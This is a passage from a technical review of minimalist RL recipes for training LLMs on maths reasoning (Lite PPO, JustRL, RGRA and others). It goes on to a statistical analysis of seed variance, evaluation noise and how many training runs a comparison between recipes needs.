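- The easy set came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems, and from the lowest level of MATH-500.
- The medium set contained the easiest problems in DeepMath-103K.
- The hard set was a random sample of DeepMath-103K in which harder problems were more likely to appear.

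Liu, Liu and colleagues removed many problems with the answer "True" or "False", because a model can get these right through faulty reasoning. Each training step used 128 prompts, with eight responses per prompt of up to about 8,000 tokens each. The published configuration allows 500 steps, or nearly 13 passes through a training set. The tests were six maths benchmarks: MATH-500, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math, AMC 2023, and AIME 2024 and 2025. The easy set overlaps with one of these tests if its description is accurate, but this would affect all recipes trained on that set alike.

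The resulting recipe, Lite PPO, uses PPO's ordinary clipped loss without a value model. It adds a particular advantage normalisation and a particular loss aggregation:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(\text{all rewards in the batch})},\qquad J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{\sum_i|o_i|}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}s_{i,t}\Big]$$

Like GRPO, Lite PPO subtracts the group's mean reward, but it divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch and weights every token equally. If one response in a group of eight is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65, while Lite PPO gives it 1.75 when the batch standard deviation is 0.5. Liu, Liu and colleagues propose this combination only for pretrained models that haven't been instruction-tuned, because averaging over tokens did not help the instruction-tuned ones.

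On the 4-billion-parameter pretrained-only model, accuracy rose steadily with Lite PPO but peaked and then fell quickly with GRPO and DAPO. Lite PPO also did better than both on the 8-billion-parameter pretrained-only model with the hard training set.

Lite PPO differs from DAPO in four ways, so its lead may not come from using two components instead of five. Both average over tokens, but Lite PPO drops the looser clipping bound, the length penalty and the replacement of uninformative prompts, and it substitutes the batch's standard deviation for the one DAPO uses. That substitution doesn't make the recipe simpler, but it could account for the whole lead, and Liu, Liu and colleagues credit it for the steady rise on the smaller model. A run of DAPO with the batch's standard deviation would have shown whether the lead came from this change or from dropping the other three components.

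The drop after the peak also matters less in practice than it appears to on a plot. The configuration saves the model every 20 steps, so a GRPO or DAPO user could keep the checkpoint from the peak. It is therefore fairer to compare the best checkpoint from each run.

The evidence is thin in other respects too. The comparison consists of curves, with no table of final scores, and the configuration gives a single random seed, 42. The curves are averaged over an 11-step window and smoothed further. Their shaded bands show how much accuracy fluctuates during training rather than the spread between repeated runs. Liu, Liu and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for model families other than Qwen3.

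### JustRL

He and colleagues tested a plain recipe in much longer runs, starting from two models with 1.5 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B. Both could already reason at length because they had been distilled, meaning trained to imitate a larger model's written solutions.

The recipe is GRPO as implemented in veRL, an open-source training library, with no KL penalty and with DAPO's clipping bounds. Each step uses 256 prompts with eight responses per prompt, each up to 15,000 tokens long. The 17,000 problems and the simple program that checks the answers both come from *DAPO*. He and colleagues used the same settings for both models and kept them fixed throughout training. They count the looser clipping bound as part of the baseline, although it was one of DAPO's innovations a few months earlier. The recipe has few parts, but each run took about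 15 days on 32 graphics processors, or some 11,500 GPU-hours.

JustRL raised the DeepSeek model's average accuracy over nine maths benchmarks from 37.65% to 54.87% in 4,380 steps. ProRL v2, which starts from the same model and goes through nine training stages, scored 53.08%. On the Nemotron model, JustRL raised accuracy from 56.74% to 64.32% in 3,440 steps, against 63.81% for QuestA. QuestA adds part of a worked solution to each training problem as a hint, which requires full solutions from a larger model. Nearly all of JustRL's half-point lead over QuestA comes from OlympiadBench, and without that benchmark the averages would differ by 0.03 points. Even a tie would support the minimalist argument, though, so such small leads don't have to be real.

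He and colleagues also report that JustRL used half the compute or less. They estimate 140 billion tokens against 280 billion for ProRL v2, and 110 billion against 260 billion for QuestA. They count every response at the maximum length, although JustRL's responses on the DeepSeek model soon averaged only 4,000 to 5,000 tokens. They also assume that the other two recipes, which filter out prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong, discard half of what they generate. Without that assumption, the totals fall to 140 billion for ProRL v2 and 130 billion for QuestA, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the compute would then be comparable. It is therefore safe to conclude that JustRL needed no more compute than ProRL v2, but the factor of two depends on a guess about how much filtering discards.

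More elaborate methods may still score higher. BroRL's developers report 57.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 52.6% for JustRL, but BroRL's estimated token budget was almost five times as large. They did not release the model, so He and colleagues could not run it on all nine benchmarks.

### The two additions that made JustRL worse

He and colleagues then tried two common additions on the DeepSeek model, in runs of more than 3,000 steps. The unmodified recipe reached about 55% on AIME 2024. With DAPO's penalty on responses that come within 4,000 tokens of the length limit, accuracy levelled off at about 50%. With the penalty and a more forgiving answer checker from another project, DeepScaleR, it levelled off at about 45%.

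The first result is the best direct evidence for the minimalists' suspicion about fixes. The model's entropy, which measures how varied its choice of next token is, stayed around 1.2 to 1.4 with the plain recipe but fell to between 0.5 and 0.6 with the length penalty. A researcher who had included the penalty from the start would have seen entropy collapse and might well have added another technique to restore it. In *DAPO*'s cumulative ablation, a length penalty raised the score by 3 points, so its effect depends on the rest of the recipe.

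It is less clear why the penalty did so much damage. He and colleagues think that it pushes the model towards short answers before it has explored enough. But the average response length was far below the penalised range for most of training. Perhaps the longest responses have a disproportionate effect, or the damage happened early, when responses averaged nearly 8,000 tokens.

The result for the checker is harder to use, because He and colleagues tested it only on top of the length penalty. They ran three of the four combinations:

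| | DAPO's checker | More forgiving checker |
|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 55% | not run |
| Length penalty | 50% | 45% |

The forgiving checker might be harmless, or even helpful, in a recipe whose entropy has not already collapsed. It also had little chance to help with this training data. It is meant to accept correct answers that a simple program would reject, but *DAPO*'s answers are all integers, so a simple program should rarely reject a correct one.

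Both ablations only add to JustRL, so they don't show that the looser clipping bound is necessary or that the recipe is as small as it could be. They also show that short tests can mislead, since the three runs separated only after about 2,000 steps.

### One response per prompt

Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, reduced the recipe much further. Their baseline samples one response to each of 32 prompts and uses the raw reward of 0 or 1 in place of an advantage, but keeps clipping and a small KL penalty. They used it to train three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, each on GSM8K and on the harder MATH dataset.

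They then restored parts one at a time. To test GRPO's advantage on its own, they sampled eight responses per prompt but updated the model on only the first, so that the other seven served purely to compute the mean and standard deviation. After that they trained on more responses per prompt, up to 64. These are the shares of test problems that each model solved at its first attempt:

| Model and data | Before RL | One response, raw reward | With GRPO's advantage | With 64 responses |
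|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| OLMo, GSM8K | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, MATH | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Llama, MATH | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, MATH | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The minimal baseline gained between 0.00 and 0.60, and using GRPO's advantage function added between 0.00 and 0.10. Xie and colleagues conclude that the choice of advantage function is not a central concern, and that it would be more useful to find out why some pairs of model and data improve so much more than others. OLMo on MATH, for example, barely improved with any method they tried.

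However, the largest gains are misleading. An instruction-tuned model that solves 22% of MATH should not fail every grade-school problem. *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same Qwen model scored 41.5% on GSM8K before any RL, and the same Llama model 37.9%. Most likely, the models in Xie and colleagues' set-up were solving problems but not writing answers in the form the checker expected. Rewarding correct answers fixes that quickly. Qwen ended at 0.45 with the minimal baseline, close to the 41.5% measured before RL. If that is what happened, the baseline mostly taught Qwen the answer format, and most of Qwen's real progress in maths came from what the baseline leaves out.

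That progress also took far more computing, because it used 64 responses per prompt instead of one. A fairer comparison fixes the total at 256 responses per step. With that total, 32 prompts with eight responses each beat 256 prompts with one each on all six pairs, by 0.01 to 0.16. Xie and colleagues also kept most of the benefit with less computing by storing earlier responses to each prompt and using them to compute the advantage. One new response with seven stored ones did about as well as eight new ones.

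### Removing terms from GRPO's loss

Carrino and colleagues started from the full GRPO loss and removed its terms. They used instruction-tuned Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 1 billion. The training set was 1,800 GSM8K problems, with eight responses of at most 512 tokens to each. To save memory, they trained small add-on matrices amounting to about a tenth of each model's parameters. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and following the required format earned 0.1. These are the scores on GSM8K, in per cent:

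| Training | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 61.1 | 37.9 |
| GRPO | 50.9 | 71.0 | 43.0 |
| Without clipping or the ratio ρ (RGRA) | 53.1 | 72.7 | 43.3 |
| Without negative advantages | 35.6 | 70.6 | 41.3 |
| Raw reward instead of an advantage | 44.7 | 63.6 | 41.1 |
| Supervised training on the best response (RAFT) | 14.1 | 67.0 | 41.8 |

Over nine benchmarks and three models, RGRA beat GRPO in 17 of 27 comparisons, lost nine and tied one. Carrino and colleagues conclude that clipping is unnecessary, but the experiment may not have tested it. With one update per batch, ρ is always 1 and the gradient of a token's contribution is

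$$\nabla_\theta(\rho\,\hat{A})=\rho\,\hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=\hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

which is exactly the RGRA update. GRPO and RGRA would be the same algorithm, and the 17 wins would be chance. The list of hyperparameters gives no number of updates per batch for GRPO. RGRA also retains the KL penalty, so the study has no result on whether that term matters.

The evidence for subtracting a baseline is better. Training on the raw reward, without a baseline, gave lower GSM8K scores than GRPO on all three models, by 1.9 to 7.4 points. Carrino and colleagues describe this as a collapse, which seems too strong, since all three models still finished above their starting scores.

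Their other main conclusion is that negative feedback is essential. When they set every negative advantage to zero, the smallest model's rewards and response lengths collapsed within 20 steps. Xie and colleagues' minimal baseline also never gives a wrong answer a negative weight, yet with it the same Qwen model trained on GSM8K without collapsing. One difference is the learning rate, which was ten times higher in Carrino and colleagues' runs. Another is the format reward, which can still give a very short wrong answer 0.1. Without negative advantages, nothing pushes that answer's probability down. Negative feedback may be essential mainly when a model can earn some reward with short wrong answers.

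### From sufficient to unnecessary

Side by side, the minimal recipes have surprisingly little in common:

| Recipe | Subtracted from the reward | Divided by | Clipping | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite PPO | Group mean | Batch standard deviation | Standard | None |
| JustRL | Group mean | Group standard deviation | Looser upper bound | None |
| One response | Nothing | Nothing | Standard | Small |
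| RGRA | Group mean | Group standard deviation | None | Small |

This variety partly supports the minimalists. Every optional part in the table is missing from at least one recipe that trained successfully, so no part is always necessary. But the recipes ran on different models and data, and a recipe that dropped all these parts at once might not work, since some parts may be unnecessary only when another is present.

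JustRL's comparison with ProRL v2 is also weak because the recipes had different goals. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes training across five domains and reports results on maths, programming and logic puzzles. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, puts ProRL v2's training set at 136,000 problems, which also cover science and instruction following. JustRL trained only on maths, and He and colleagues compared the models only on maths. A tie might mean that ProRL v2's extra techniques are useless, or that they made up for the training devoted to other subjects.

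The length limits also differ. ProRL v2 was trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens and JustRL with about twice that, while He and colleagues tested both with 32,000. Yang re-measured 20 released models under one protocol and separated two sources of improvement: finishing more answers within the token limit and getting more of the finished answers right. On physics problems with an 8,000-token limit, ProRL v2 finished 99% of its answers, up from 45% for the model it started from, and this higher completion rate accounted for its entire gain.

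The two recipes that start from the Nemotron model show the same problem. QuestA, measured on physics at its own training limit, gained 5.1 points from being right more often but lost 3.6 because it ran out of tokens more often. JustRL gained 2.4 points from being right more often and 1.3 from running out of tokens less often. Which recipe looks better may therefore depend on how many tokens the test allows. Yang declines to explain why some recipes gain more than others, because they "differ in data, steps and algorithm at once".

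A real ablation would run the ProRL v2 and JustRL recipes from the same starting model, on the same problems and with the same length limit and budget. Adding ProRL v2's techniques to JustRL one at a time would show even more, because it would measure the effect of each. He et al. say they lacked the compute for extensive controlled comparisons, and they do not claim to know which parts of their recipe made it work.

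The plain recipe can also become unstable. Khatri and colleagues' baseline, very similar to JustRL, broke down once too many responses were hitting the length limit. JustRL's responses became shorter without a length penalty, which may be why it never had this problem. Following their own rule, the minimalists would add a component in Khatri and colleagues' setting, such as the 32-bit final layer.

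## The case that many reported differences are noise

Much of the evidence for both views comes from comparisons with one training run per recipe. JustRL finished half a point ahead of QuestA, for example, but that lead is informative only if training and testing JustRL again would give almost the same score. Sceptics argue that a difference between two recipes means little unless it is larger than the variation from retraining and retesting a single recipe. They claim that many experiments are too small to detect effects of the size reported, even if the details of a recipe do matter.

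### Two kinds of variation

A training run randomly chooses the order of the problems and samples every response the model learns from. A different seed (the number that starts the random number generator) therefore produces a different model, and the spread of scores across such runs is the training-seed variance. Retesting a finished model also changes its score, because the model samples its answers, and so would using a different set of questions. These two effects make up the evaluation noise.

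Suppose a test has N questions, the model answers each one k times, and p_i is its chance of getting question i right. If the sources of variation are independent, the variance of the score is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score})=\sigma_{\mathrm{train}}^2+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{mean}[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,]}{Nk}$$

The first term is the variance between training runs. The second comes from the choice of questions, because some are harder than others, and the third comes from sampling the answers. Because the variances add, a standard deviation of 3 points from training and 4 points from evaluation gives a total standard deviation of 5 points, not 7.

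When the model answers each question once, the last two terms add up to p̄(1 − p̄)/N, where p̄ is the average accuracy and N is the number of questions. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 points. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. For a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error is at most 1.6 points.

Many papers report avg@32, the average over 32 answers to each question. This shrinks only the third term. Imagine a model that always solves ten of the 30 questions, never solves another ten, and solves the last ten half the time. These are the standard errors of its score, in points:

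| | Same 30 questions again | A fresh set of 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per question | 5.3 | 9.1 |
| avg@32 | 0.9 | 7.5 |

The left column applies to claims about AIME 2024 itself, where avg@32 reduces the noise a great deal. The right column applies to claims about competition maths in general, where sampling 32 answers to each of the 30 questions is hardly better than sampling one answer to each. Neither column includes variance between training seeds.

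Testing both recipes on the same questions removes much of the variation in the right column. Suppose a second model solves the ten middling questions 70% of the time instead of 50%, a gain of 6.7 points overall. If each model had its own set of 30 questions, the choice of questions alone would give that gain a standard error of 10.7 points. With a shared set, the standard error is 1.7 points, because the questions that both models always solve or never solve cancel out.

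Jerge, Pelczar and Downes (2026), in *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels*, used such a paired comparison to test a variant of GRPO on a model that takes images and text. The variant adds random noise to the model's internal state for half of each group of responses. On 10,038 questions from five benchmarks, it beat plain GRPO by about one point. If each model had answered a separate set of questions that size, the difference would have a standard error of 0.7 points, and a one-point gain would not be statistically significant. They used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and found p = 0.001.

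That p-value applies to two particular trained models. As Jerge and colleagues point out, a paired test measures the difference between models, not the variance between seeds. When they trained both recipes again with a second seed, the gain was 0.7 points instead of 1.0, with p = 0.09. Pooling the questions from both seeds gave a very small p-value, but the pooled test still treats thousands of questions as separate evidence when there are only two pairs of training runs.

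### Testing the same models again

The best-known sceptical study is *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, April 2025). It tested nine released reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the seed that controls the sampling of answers. The tests included AIME 2024 and the 40-question AMC 2023. The study retrained no models, so its spread figures measure only the third term of the formula.

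A single score on AIME is typically off by about 5 points. That is a large error, but smaller than some of the figures Hochlehnert and colleagues give. Their text reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, and a caption describes variation of up to 15 points on AIME and 13 on AMC. But with one answer to each of AIME's 30 questions, the standard deviation can't be above about 9 points, and with AMC's 40 questions the limit is about 8. The figure of 15 is probably the gap between the best and worst of the 20 scores. That gap is typically 3.7 standard deviations, so the standard deviation would be about 4 points. This fits their main results, where most models have a standard deviation of 3 to 7 points on AIME 2024.

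They also varied the conditions of the test:

- Temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, changed a model's average score by up to 15 points between 0 and 1.
- Top-p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens, changed it by up to 8 points.
- Running the same test on five computing clusters gave differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6 for a 7-billion-parameter one.
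- Leaving out the chat template, the standard markers around a user's message, lowered the scores of instruction-tuned models. So did a tight limit on response length.

Some of the hardware effect is probably also sampling noise. With ten seeds per cluster and a standard deviation of 6 points, five identical clusters would typically differ by about 4 points from best to worst. Noise could therefore explain the 6-point gap, but not easily the 8-point gap. Noise may also explain some of the difference between two evaluation programs that scored the same model at 22.2% and 17.7% on AIME 2024, since each score is an average over only three seeds.

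The effects of temperature and top-p matter more, because published papers use different settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues list temperatures from 0 to 0.7, response limits from 3,000 to about 32,000 tokens, and averages over 1 to 64 answers. These choices can account for the entire difference between two papers' scores. Running more seeds doesn't fix this, because the settings shift every run's score in the same direction.

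### What remained of the published gains

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested the released models under one protocol, with ten seeds on AIME and three on MATH-500. These are their averages, in per cent, for several models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
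| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found almost none of that improvement. They concluded that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly. They illustrate this with a plot in which the gains of all these models on AIME 2024 are within the starting model's seed-to-seed variation.

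That range is appropriate for judging a paper that tested its model once, but it is too strict for averages over ten tests. The standard error of the difference between two such averages is only 2 to 3 points. FastCuRL's gain of 7.6 points on AIME 2024 is 3.7 standard errors, and STILL-3's gain of 6.0 is 2.6, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain either. Their gains were smaller on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the older test. In the retest, some published gains disappeared, while others remained but may not carry over to new questions.

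Gains from RL on pretrained-only models held up much better. Oat-Zero, for example, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, where the standard deviation between tests was at most half a percentage point.

Hochlehnert and colleagues were pessimistic about distilled models and wrote that a reliable and scalable RL recipe was still lacking, but JustRL later reached 52.6% on AIME 2024 from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that they had measured at 28.7%. The two groups used different test settings, which could account for several points of that gain but hardly for all 24. The study's warning about small differences doesn't depend on its pessimism about RL. If anything, the warning is incomplete, because testing a released model 20 times doesn't show what a second training run would have produced.

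### Training the same recipe again

Several papers from 2026 fill part of that gap, although most of them repeated each recipe only two or three times:

- Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. This was supervised training on written solutions, not RL.
- Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared supervised training, GRPO and a family of methods that learn from pairs of better and worse answers. The best known of that family is direct preference optimisation (DPO).
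- Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, compared GRPO with a variant, Cue-GRPO, that gives more credit to correct responses whose method is rare within the group.
- Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, compared GRPO with VEPO, which adds a bonus for variety among correct responses.

The spreads they measured differ by a factor of more than ten:

| Study | Test | Runs per recipe | Standard deviation between runs, in points |
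|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 1,000 questions in Greek | 3 | 4.4 |
| Li, supervised and preference training | GSM8K | 3 | 0.3 to 2.2 |
| Li, GRPO | GSM8K | 3 | 0.6 |
| Cao and colleagues | 90 AIME questions, up to 256 answers each | 3 | 1.2 (GRPO), 2.2 (Cue-GRPO) |
| Fu and colleagues | Average of six maths benchmarks, avg@32 | 3 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Jerge and colleagues | Average of five benchmarks | 2 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

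These figures are rough, and each includes some evaluation noise. We can estimate that noise for Fu and colleagues because they started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested, and used the same six benchmarks. Combining the spreads from Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests and dividing by √32 gives a sampling noise of about 0.24 points for the six-benchmark average. The spread between GRPO runs was 0.46 points, so roughly a quarter of the variance comes from sampling answers and the rest from training.

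The largest spread comes from a single bad run. Kirouane and Petrocheilos got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 from three seeds. In the middle run, the model failed to write its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, and its score on logic problems fell by about 20 points. Such occasional failures are worse for a comparison than ordinary scatter, because a researcher who trains each recipe once can't tell that one of them failed by bad luck. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had already interpreted several differences between training sets and recipes, all smaller than the 7.7 points between their best and worst seeds. They report that the repeated runs invalidated five of their written conclusions.

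The results of Cao and colleagues show a ranking that depends on the seed. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right, and averaged it over values of k up to a maximum. This is how far Cue-GRPO was ahead of GRPO, in points:

| Maximum k | Seed 7 | Seed 42 | Seed 123 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | +0.59 | +1.44 | −0.45 |
| 128 | +1.08 | +2.01 | −0.12 |
| 256 | +1.90 | +2.86 | +0.63 |

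At the two smaller budgets, GRPO beats Cue-GRPO with seed 123. At the largest, Cue-GRPO wins with all three seeds, by 1.8 points on average, but with only three pairs of runs the 95% confidence interval is about −1.0 to 4.6. Comparing runs with different seeds could have reversed the ranking there too, since GRPO with seed 42 scored 39.9, more than Cue-GRPO with seed 7 or seed 123. The main results use seed 42, which happened to give the largest gain of the three.

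Cao and colleagues trained GRPO again for their ablations, and this run scored 32.6 at a maximum k of 128, compared with 35.0 for the run in their main results. They advise against comparing scores between the two sets of runs, which is sensible because the 2.4-point gap between the two GRPO runs is larger than the 2.0 points by which Cue-GRPO beat GRPO.

In the work of Fu and colleagues, by contrast, VEPO beat GRPO with every seed on both models. The gains were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on the smaller model and 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 on the larger. Even with only three pairs of runs, the 95% interval for the average gain on the larger model is about 1.5 to 2.9 points. The average gain of 2.2 points is not much bigger than Cue-GRPO's 1.8, but it is more convincing because it varied so little between seeds and because six benchmarks with 32 answers per question leave little evaluation noise.

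### When different seeds gave identical runs

Repeated runs are useful only if the seed affects the run. Li trained each method with several seeds, and each supervised or preference-based method gave exactly the same results with every seed. DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, for instance, scored 51.18% on GSM8K with seeds 42, 123 and 456.

The cause was a default setting in PyTorch, the software library Li used. PyTorch's DistributedSampler sets the order in which training examples reach the processors, and it uses seed 0 unless the programmer passes another, which Li's code did not do. These methods learn from a fixed set of answers and start from fixed weights, so the seed could have changed only the order of the data. GRPO was unaffected because it samples new responses during training.

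Li corrected the code and trained five methods again. The scores on GSM8K, in per cent, were:

| Method | With the bug | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 54.66 | 53.90 | 55.19 | 53.98 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54 | 52.16 | 52.01 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33 | 53.22 | 48.90 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58 | 49.43 | 48.22 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85 | 38.06 | 41.09 |

The order of the averages did not change, and supervised training came first and SimPO last for every seed. KTO and IPO, two relatives of DPO, swapped places with seed 123. All five original scores were above the corrected averages, and for DPO and SimPO they were above all three corrected runs. Anyone who took the identical scores as proof that a method was stable would have overestimated SimPO by almost 5 points. Every method had used the same data order, which may have been a lucky one.

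A reported spread of exactly zero is therefore a reason to check the code. Li's main results still include several such spreads, because the corrected runs cover only the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Li suspects the same default has affected other studies, which is plausible because it causes no visible failure.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose researchers train each of two recipes n times, and the standard deviation between runs is s points. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of s√(2/n). To detect a true difference of d points 80% of the time, with the usual 5% significance level, d has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 come from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the demand for 80% power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that exists. Solving for n gives

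$$n\approx 2\left(\frac{2.8\,s}{d}\right)^2\approx 16\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

With a spread of one point, detecting a one-point difference takes 16 runs of each recipe, and detecting a half-point difference takes 64. A two-point difference takes four, though the formula somewhat underestimates the number needed when there are so few runs.

The spread s includes the evaluation noise, so better testing reduces the number of runs, but only up to a point. Here is the calculation for a one-point difference on a fixed set of 30 questions, if the training spread is one point and a single test has a sampling noise of 5 points:

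| Test | Sampling noise | Total spread | Runs per recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per question | 5.0 | 5.1 | 416 |
| avg@32 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 29 |
| Unlimited answers | 0 | 1.0 | 16 |

Sampling 32 answers per test question instead of one reduces the number of training runs needed per recipe by almost 400. Further testing helps little, because the remaining variation comes from training.

Few groups have enough compute for 16 runs per recipe at a realistic scale. Khatri and colleagues spent 16,000 GPU-hours on each leave-one-out run, so comparing two recipes with 16 runs each would take 512,000 GPU-hours, more than their entire study used. Li's GRPO runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 2.8 GPU-hours each, so the same comparison would take about 90 GPU-hours. Running enough repeats for good statistics is therefore practical mainly for small models and short runs, whose results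 may not hold at larger scale.

Planning such a study is also difficult, because the number of runs needed depends on the square of the standard deviation between runs, which is poorly known. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 runs per recipe, and that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. But they estimated the standard deviation, 4.4 points, from only three runs. Its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7, so the 6.3-point effect could require anywhere from 3 to about 400 runs per recipe. The ScaleRL margin also comes from three runs, so it is uncertain for the same reason.

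Training both recipes with the same seeds can help, as it did for Fu and colleagues. If a shared seed gives both recipes the same order of problems, some of the random variation cancels, as it does with shared test questions. The relevant spread is then the spread of the differences between paired runs, and the number of pairs needed is about 8 times (spread/difference) squared. It is uncertain how much random variation two RL runs share, since their responses diverge after the first update.

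### Testing many variants

The calculation so far assumes a single comparison that the researchers chose in advance, but recipe research usually involves many. If 20 variants were all as good as the baseline and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 single runs would, on average, score about 1.9 points above the true mean. A paper that compared that run with one run of the baseline would, on average, report a gain of nearly 2 points.

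Li's sweep covers 20 DPO variants, including plain DPO, with five seeds each. Comparing the other 19 with plain DPO at the 5% level would give at least one false positive about 62% of the time if the tests were independent. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and here requires p < 0.0026. The best variant, ORPO, was 4.1 points ahead of plain DPO with p = 0.013, which would be significant in a single test but not after the correction. Only SimPO differed significantly from plain DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse.

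Li concludes that changes to the loss function bring negligible gains, which goes further than the data allow. According to Li, five seeds give 80% power to detect a difference of one point. But DPO's spread was 2.3 points, for which the formula above gives a detectable difference of about 4 points, or 5.5 with the corrected threshold. ORPO's advantage could therefore be real even though it failed the test. The sweep rules out very large gains over DPO, but not gains of 2 or 3 points, which many researchers would consider worth publishing.

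Li also reports that 12 of the 20 variants ended training with identical losses for all five seeds, apparently because of the sampler bug. Li's tests always took the model's most probable next token, so identical models should have got identical scores. But the results list a spread in test scores for every variant, the smallest being 0.6 points. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the p-values deserve little weight.

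Selection also happens within a table of results. In *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) compared GRPO with three versions of a method that adds noise to the model's parameters. They used two models and six maths benchmarks, which makes 36 comparisons. They highlight a 5.8-point gain by their best version on AIME 2026. With eight answers per question, the two scores have standard errors of about 3 points each, so the gain is only 1.4 times the standard error of the difference. The largest of 36 differences would often be bigger than that by chance.

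An average over all six benchmarks is a better basis for a claim, because nobody has picked out the most favourable one. The average gains were 1.0 and 1.5 points. Venkatkrishna and colleagues give these averages standard errors of 0.35 to 0.51 points, but if the errors on the six benchmarks are independent, the standard errors for the individual benchmarks combine to about 1.0 to 1.1. One run would then not be enough to establish either gain. The claim depends mainly on their report that the advantage over GRPO held across three training seeds.

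The simplest way to remove the bias that comes from picking the best of many variants is to choose the winner with one set of runs and measure it with another. A group that has tried 20 variants can retrain the best one and the baseline with new seeds and report only the new scores. This takes far fewer runs than repeating all 20.

### What a few runs can show

Defenders of large sweeps can answer much of this by pointing out that large effects need few runs, because the number required falls with the square of the effect's size. For example, the 32-bit final layer raised the asymptote of Khatri and colleagues' baseline by 0.09. Even if the spread between runs were 0.03, twice the largest variation they saw in ScaleRL, the formula would give only two runs of each recipe. Their validation set is also large enough that sampling answers adds at most 0.4 points of noise, and they tested every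 recipe on the same questions.

A single run can be enough to show that something is broken. Li's implementation of the CISPO loss scored 0.15% on GSM8K with a 500-million-parameter model that had scored 19.6% before training, a drop too large to be a plausible seed effect. But the result doesn't show that CISPO is a bad loss function, since Khatri and colleagues chose it for ScaleRL after their own tests. Repeating Li's run with more seeds wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the two groups used different implementations and settings.

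Whole training curves help in a more limited way. A curve through dozens of checkpoints averages out much of the evaluation noise and shows whether a lead persists or appears only at the last measurement. But all checkpoints of a run share one training seed, so an unlucky early phase that pushes the model towards worse solutions affects every later checkpoint. A smooth curve can therefore make a result look far more certain than it is.

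Repeating a comparison across settings can partly replace repeating it across seeds. For example, when Xie and colleagues held the number of responses per step fixed, eight responses per prompt beat one on all six pairs of model and dataset. If the two were equally good, there would be only a 1 in 32 chance of either one winning all six. This reasoning requires the results to come from separate training runs. RGRA's 17 wins over GRPO come from only three trained models, so a single lucky run could account for several of them.

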